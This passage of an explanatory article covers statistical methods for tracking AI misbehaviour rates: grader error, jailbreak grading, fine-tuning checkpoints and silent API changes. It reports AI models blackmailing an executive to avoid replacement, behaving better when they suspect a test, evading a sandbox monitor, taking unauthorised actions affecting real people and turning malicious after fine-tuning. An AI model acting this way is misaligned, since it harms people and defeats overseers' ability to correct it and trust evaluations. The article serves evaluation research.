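They also assume that failures are independent. In the switching version of model C, bad episodes last 10 responses on average and the overall failure rate is 2%. A chart set to detect a rise from 2% to 4%, again with a threshold of 4, should give a false alarm about every 9,000 responses if failures are independent. But about a third of model C's bad episodes contain six or more failures, so the chart would raise an alarm about every 750 responses, even with no change in the model's failure rate or dwell times.

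Xie's formulation allows for this by looking for a change in how the score behaves given everything before it. For model C, a monitor could use a hidden Markov model to predict the chance of failure at each response, then check whether failures occur more often than predicted. Xie's article is a proposal without experiments, so it gives no false-alarm rates or detection delays for a real language model. It also mentions control charts for groups of agents, where a fixed baseline may not work because the agents learn. Updating the baseline solves that problem, but a slow deterioration can then become part of the baseline and never trigger an alarm.

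An always-valid test limits the total risk of a false alarm, however often anyone looks. After k failures in n responses, the evaluator calculates how much better the higher rate explains the data than the lower one:

L = (p₂/p₁)^k × [(1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)]^(n − k).

If the true rate is p₁, the probability that L ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. When testing a rate of 1% against 2%, twelve failures in 500 responses give L = 29, so the evaluator can stop and report a rise. If the true rate is 2%, L takes about 800 responses on average to reach 20. If the size of the rise is unknown, the evaluator can average L over a range of higher rates chosen in advance, and the 5% limit still holds.

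This test suits a new release better than long-term monitoring. After 10,000 responses at 1%, log L has fallen to about −31. If the rate then doubled, it would take about 8,000 more responses just for L to return to 1. A CUSUM chart reacts faster to a late change because its total never falls below zero, although it will eventually give a false alarm.

### Faster switching at the same average rate

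None of these tests would detect a model switching more often if its average failure rate stayed the same. If model C's bad episodes shorten from 10 responses to 5 and its good ones from 240 to 120, bad episodes come twice as often, but the model still spends 4% of its time in the bad state and fails in 2% of responses.

To detect a doubling in the rate of episodes, an evaluator has to count the episodes in two equally long periods. If there are E₁ in the first and E₂ in the second, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is about √(1/E₁ + 1/E₂). For 5% significance and 80% power, log 2 must be at least 2.80 standard errors. Since E₂ is expected to be twice E₁, the evaluator needs about 25 episodes before the change and 49 after. Model C has an episode every 250 responses at first, so each period has to cover about 6,100 responses.

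That assumes the evaluator can see the state. An evaluator who has only pass/fail marks misses every episode without a failure, which is 9% of the original episodes and 17% when episodes are half as long. The number of detected episodes therefore grows by a factor of only 1.83, and each period has to cover about 9,000 responses. Gaps between failures within an episode make the count even less certain.

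A cruder check is to compare how often two responses ten apart in the same run both fail. In model C, this probability falls from 0.0036 to 0.0013 when the switching rate doubles. For neighbouring responses, it falls only slightly, from 0.0090 to 0.0080.

### Misaligned traits during fine-tuning

The most detailed published series tracking changes in misbehaviour come from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller data set. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, fine-tuned to write insecure code, also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Several groups have since tested saved checkpoints to find when it begins.

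In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 coding examples, using two random seeds for each model. They trained one copy on insecure code and a comparison copy on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Each copy completed 240 sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the 720 completions from 0 to 10. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned than their comparison copies on both seeds, while three other models did so on one seed.

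For these five models, the researchers looked for the last checkpoint, out of about 40 steps, without a significant difference between the copies.

| Model | Last safe step, first seed | Last safe step, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no significant rise | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | no significant rise | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | no significant rise | 36 |

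On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task by their last safe step. In DeepSeek-V3.1's first run, the two copies' scores were nearly equal up to step 8 and then diverged sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping early can prevent the misalignment with little loss of task performance.

The last safe step depends on the size of the test as well as on the model. If misalignment were scored pass/fail with a 1% baseline, the rate would have to reach about 3% before 720 independent completions per copy had an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The actual test provides less information because it uses three completions of each sentence. A larger test would probably find significant differences earlier, so the model would have learned less of the task by the last safe step. The same problem affects the comparison of seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's difference of 1.34 points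 on its first seed was not significant, while Qwen3-235B's smaller difference of 1.02 was. A model with no significant rise may therefore still have been affected.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* gives a less hopeful result. None of its 29 learning schedules, all for one model and one type of data, improved broad alignment while keeping the training loss as low or lower. Both findings can be true, because a model may write insecure code almost as reliably as it ever will while its loss is still falling. But they don't show how much a developer gives up by stopping early.

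Park, Chauhan and Liu (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2026) tested a model much more often, every two steps over 210 to 281 checkpoints. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data, each in a normal, a mildly corrupted and a strongly corrupted version. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for invented facts and for malice. With corrupted medical data, malice appeared at steps 14 to 16, within the first 4% of training. By step 20, malice scores had reached 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong one. With checkpoints only every 20 steps, this rise would have looked like a single jump.

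Invented facts began to rise at step 2, and Park and colleagues propose them as an early warning that leads malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints. But malice began to rise at steps 14 to 16, only six or seven checkpoints later, so the longer figure must come from some other comparison of the two curves. The warning also failed in mathematics, where the score for invented facts passed 60 while malice stayed below 1. The experiment had only one run for each version of the data, so it can't show how much the lead varies between seeds.

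*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study from OpenAI, reports that hallucination increases with any amount of fine-tuning, harmless or malicious. A monitor that relied on hallucination would need a comparison run on harmless data, and an alarm threshold above the rise in that run.

Other researchers have looked for warnings in the training process. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that misalignment sets in abruptly, with signs in the small set of added weights that fine-tuning adjusts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment and looked for similar signs, including changes in the direction of those weights and in the size of the training updates. Some changes appeared, but they were inconsistent between phases and did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. The internal drift went back and forth whether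 the model was getting better or worse. The behaviour was also sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, so a transition found with one data set may not occur at the same step, or at all, with another.

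## Changes in the evaluation that look like changes in the model

The comparisons in the previous section assume that only the model changes between two tests. But evaluators also replace graders, rewrite prompts, fix faulty tasks and add tools, often just when a new model arrives. On the measurement view, these changes explain the rise or fall in the measured rate. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces sampling error but not the bias these changes introduce. Suppose a new grader flags 1.2% of a model's outputs where the old one flagged 1.0%, a bias of 0.2 percentage points. With 1,000 responses per test, the difference looks like chance (p = 0.67). With 100,000, the p-value is about 2 in 100,000, and the evaluator reports a rise in misbehaviour although the model is the same.

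### How a grader's errors enter the rate

A grader's sensitivity s is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If the true failure rate is p, correctly flagged failures make up sp of all outputs and wrongly flagged harmless ones make up f(1 − p). The apparent rate is therefore

q = sp + f(1 − p).

Suppose p is 0.1%, s is 90% and f is 0.5%. The table shows the expected counts in 100,000 responses.

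| | Real failures | Harmless outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,400 | 99,410 |

The grader is right about 99.5% of outputs, yet about 85% of the outputs it flags are harmless. The apparent rate of 0.59% is also a poor measure of the model's behaviour. If the true rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the apparent rate rises only to 0.68%. If the model stays the same but the grader's false-alarm rate rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, the apparent rate rises to 0.69%. Detecting the doubling takes about 124,000 responses per model with this grader, compared with 23,500 with a perfect one.

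Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In the example, (0.59% − 0.5%)/(90% − 0.5%) returns the true rate of 0.1%. But an evaluator has to estimate f and s from outputs that people have labelled, and those estimates have sampling errors of their own. With n graded responses, m₀ outputs known to be harmless and m₁ known failures, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

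√[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f).

With 100,000 responses, 10,000 harmless examples and 200 failures, the standard error is 0.083 percentage points, so the 95% interval around the corrected rate of 0.1% includes zero. If f and s were known exactly, it would be 0.027 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small. Here s − f is nearly 0.9, and the correction still fails because the false-alarm rate is five times the failure rate.

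More labels help if they go to the right kind of output. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes an adaptive way to allocate labels that shortens the interval. In this example, almost all the labels should go to harmless outputs, and it would take about 85,000 of them to bring the uncertainty in f down to the sampling error in q.

For rare failures, it takes much less work to read everything the grader flags. A person who reads the 590 flagged outputs will find about 90 real failures. Dividing 90 by the grader's sensitivity gives an estimate of 100 failures in 100,000 outputs, with a standard error of about 0.011 percentage points. This calculation doesn't need the false-alarm rate, but it still needs the sensitivity, because finding the ten missed failures directly would mean reading the 99,410 unflagged outputs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had this problem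 with a monitor for cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, ran it on examples of cheating that people had found, and reported the results as lower bounds because the monitor might still miss some cases. Such results are lower bounds only if few false alarms remain.

A correction measured on one model may also be wrong for the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that evaluators can reuse s and f only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on both models' outputs. Larsen's byte-identical responses (see the opening section) suggest that these rates often differ. Suppose the new model writes longer answers, and the grader's false-alarm rate on them is 0.6% instead of 0.5%. An evaluator who corrects with the old figure gets 0.21%, so the model's rate seems to have roughly doubled when the true rate is still 0.1%. Methods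 that use labelled outputs from the tested model don't assume equal error rates, but they need new labels for every version.

### One set of answers, several success rates

Graders can differ far more than this when they apply different definitions of failure. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreaks (methods of getting round a model's safety training). They used 50 harmful requests on each of three small open-weight models and judged the answers in three ways. A keyword check counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. A trained classifier scored how risky the answer was. The language model Qwen3-30B used written criteria to judge whether the answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

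| Test | Keyword check | Classifier | Qwen3 grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request translated into a rare language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Request placed in a science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Request rephrased persuasively | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Plain request, 100 answers each (Llama 2 only) | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight under two procedures and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 final answers that one model, Vicuna, gave to translated requests only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase and gives no help. A developer who switched from the keyword check to the Qwen3 grader between two releases would see this attack's success rate fall by 93 percentage points with no change in the model.

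No single correction would fix the keyword check. If the Qwen3 grader were always right and the keyword check caught every real success, the check's false-alarm rate would be 96% on translated requests and 46% on the science-fiction ones. Nobody has validated the Qwen3 grader in this setting, though, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the grader is the accurate one. Some of the gaps also arise because the procedures chose differently among several answers to the same request. The order of the models was more robust than the rates. Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna was the least safe and Llama 2 the safest under all three procedures.

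The last row of the table comes from repeated attempts. When Llama 2 answered each plain request once, none of the three procedures counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, the keyword check counted a request as a success if it accepted any of the answers, while the other two procedures each judged one answer chosen from the 100. Some of these successes could be occasional grader errors, as in Angell and colleagues' tests with 10,000 answers per request. In an informal manual review, about 42% of requests had a real success, so repeated sampling probably exposed real failures, but the size of the increase depends on the grader.

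A rate can also change because evaluators change which runs they count. In December 2026 AISI published tests of whether models could leave a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure leaves out runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of the total. Over all runs, the success rate is about 16%. Either way of counting is legitimate, but a comparison between models is valid only if it counts runs the same way for each.

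### Suspicion of being tested

An evaluator may leave signs of a test in the model's input, such as fictional company names or a task that leaves only one option. If the model behaves better when it treats the situation as a test, the measured rate is an average over runs where it does and runs where it doesn't, weighted by how common each kind is.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email. The model could read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic added a notice asking the model to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment, and drew 500 samples. The model wrote that the situation was real in 21.4% of the samples, wrote that it was an evaluation in 64.8%, and reached no conclusion in 13.8%. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the samples it had called real and in 6.5% of those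 it had called an evaluation.

Suppose these two rates are fixed, and let w be the share of runs in which the model concludes that it is being tested. Leaving out undecided runs, the measured blackmail rate is

0.065w + 0.551(1 − w).

At w = 20% this is 45%, and at w = 80% it is 16%. The measured rate has fallen by almost two-thirds, although the model is as likely as before to resort to blackmail in each kind of run. With about 35 runs of each model, the fall would be statistically significant most of the time. An evaluator who records what the model concluded in each run can compare the models at the same value of w. At w = 50%, both would have a rate of 31%, and the apparent improvement would disappear.

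Adding the notice also changed the set-up. Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail in 86% or 96% of samples without the notice, depending on the version of the scenario. The overall rate with it was between 16% and 30%, depending on what happened in the undecided runs. Anthropic suggests that models may assume a situation is real unless a prompt raises the question.

A mixture of this kind can produce the same results as any of the other explanations. If some scenarios look more artificial than others, the failure rate will vary by prompt, as it would under the fixed-differences view. If the model settles the question at the start of a long run and keeps to its conclusion, some runs will be good and others bad, as with model C. If a clue turns up halfway through a run, the model will seem to switch states.

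Anthropic cautions that what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who found that stated suspicion had little causal effect on benchmark behaviour in open-weight reasoning models. But a speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a scheming experiment in which covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed the reasoning about being tested. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most open-weight models on scenarios similar to Anthropic's, and warns that monitoring outputs will miss any awareness that models act on without stating it. In that case, sorting runs by what the model wrote would misclassify many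 runs in which the model suspected a test.

For the newest models, there may be hardly any unsuspicious runs left to compare. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises its pre-release tests of models. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That leaves only about four runs in 100 that could serve as a comparison group. The 96% can't be used as w in the formula above, because a model can consider whether it is being evaluated without concluding that it is.

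Anthropic used a narrower measure in its own behavioural audits and got a lower figure. It checked the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found these signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic published almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

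Even without that estimate, the two shares allow a rough bound. In the sandbox test from the previous section, the rate fell from 21% for Mythos 5.1 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. If awareness was as common there as in the audits and prevented every violation, its rise from 35% to 43% would lower the rate only from 21% to 18% (a factor of 0.57/0.65). To explain the whole fall, the share for Mythos 5.2 would have to be about 90%. On these figures, awareness accounts for only a small part of the improvement. However, the sandbox scenarios differed from the audits, and AISI's result shows that awareness can be far more common in some tests than in others.

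Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI test of hacking ability. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the difference. AISI has also changed the set-up. It gave Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice for such tests at the time, but has since stopped doing so. A later model tested without internet access would have far less opportunity to affect anyone outside the test, whatever its disposition.

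### Models that change without notice

Outside evaluators usually access a model through an endpoint, an address where a provider runs the model for customers. Providers can change the weights, numerical precision, hidden instructions or hardware without changing the model's name, so two measurements under the same name may come from different systems.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and requested one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The log-probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, so they compared averages over two neighbouring windows of 24 requests. They reported a change only if the averages differed greatly, both in absolute terms and relative to that endpoint's usual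 fluctuations.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, there would be a 19% chance of at least one between two tests three months apart. The rate varied between providers, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. All but three changes affected open-weight models, whose published weights might lead users to expect stability. The researchers had contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer and two declined to give details, although one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

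The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning on small models, and hourly checks cost about $0.14 per endpoint per year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. An alarm also doesn't show what changed or whether it matters for safety. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider's software splits text into tokens.

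In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed the need for log-probabilities by looking for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If the two tokens' scores differ by Δ and no other token comes close, the leading token's probability at temperature T is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/T)). At a temperature of 0.001, a tie gives each token 50%, while a difference of 0.01 gives the leader 99.995%. A tiny change in the model can therefore turn a prompt with two common answers into one with a single common answer. The same change would have no visible effect on a prompt where the leader is ahead by 3.

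To find such prompts, they sent many short inputs three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that produced more than one answer. They recorded 50 reference answers for each of five prompts, then compared them with three new answers per prompt at every check. Hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, around a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only output text. In a 23-day trial with daily checks on 53 endpoints, eight changed. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

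This trial counted only changes with at least four stable days on either side, so it would have missed brief faults and faults that affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. To an evaluator, such a fault would look like a model with occasional bad runs.

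Graders are often language models behind endpoints too. If the provider changes the grader, the failure rate can jump even though the tested model hasn't changed, so an evaluator who tracks the tested model's endpoint should also track the grader's.

### Bridging two evaluations

Suppose the old model failed in 1.0% of responses in last year's set-up and the new model fails in 2.0% in this year's. The developer can rerun the old model in the new set-up, and ideally the new model in the old one, to find out how much of the rise is due to the set-up.

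| | Old set-up | New set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| New model | 1.1% | 2.0% |

With these results, the set-up accounts for most of the rise. It is uncertain whether the new model is any worse, because confirming a difference between 1.8% and 2.0% would take about 73,000 responses per model. A bridge between two evaluations needs as many samples as any other comparison of rates. It also requires the old model to be available and unchanged, and the endpoint studies show that an outsider can't assume this. An older model may also look safe in a new set-up only because it can't use the new tools well enough to do harm.

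Interleaving the two versions protects the comparison from changes during the test. The evaluator sends requests to both in random order over the same days and uses the same grader. If the grader changes on the third day, the change affects both models' results, whereas it would distort the comparison if the old model had run first and the new one afterwards. Interleaving doesn't help with comparisons to last year's published figure, or when the set-up affects the two models differently, for instance because only one of them recognises the test.

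Evaluators can compare results over longer periods by including the same control prompts in every test. The most informative controls are prompts on which the model's answer is uncertain, for the same reason that tied tokens are useful. If a change raises the log-odds of failure by 0.2 on every prompt, a control prompt's failure rate rises from 50% to 55%, which takes about 1,600 samples per test to detect. A rise from 1% to 1.2% takes about 36,000. Stable results on the controls do not prove that rates on other prompts are stable, and controls lose their value once they leak into a model's training data or a provider recognises them.

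Regrading saved outputs is the easiest remedy, since it needs no new responses from the tested model. Suppose the old grader flagged 60 of 10,000 saved outputs and the new one flags 90, with 50 in common. A person can read the 50 outputs on which they disagree (40 newly flagged and 10 no longer flagged) to see which grader is right more often. Regrading shows the effect of changing the grader, but only for outputs like the saved ones. It can't detect an effect of new prompts or tools, and the new grader may make different errors on the new model's style of writing. The archive also has to be complete. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if an attack stops as soon as a grader reports success, that grader has already affected which answers are available to regrade.

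Changing one factor at a time shows which part of a set-up is responsible for a change in results. Nguyen and colleagues changed two at once. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request first beat the science-fiction attack by 64% to 32%. It then lost by 16% to 66% after they changed the number of answers allowed and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so they could not say which change caused its fall.

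This approach can miss the effects of factors that act together. Suppose a scenario contains two signs that it is a test, an implausible company name and a notice about monitoring, and either one is enough to make the model suspicious in 80% of runs. Removing only one of them leaves the blackmail rate at 16%, but removing both might lower suspicion to 20% and raise the rate to 45%. Testing every combination would reveal this, but five factors with two settings each have 32 combinations, compared with six conditions when the evaluator changes one factor at a time. A reasonable compromise is to test all combinations only for factors likely to interact, such as the model version and the signs of a test.
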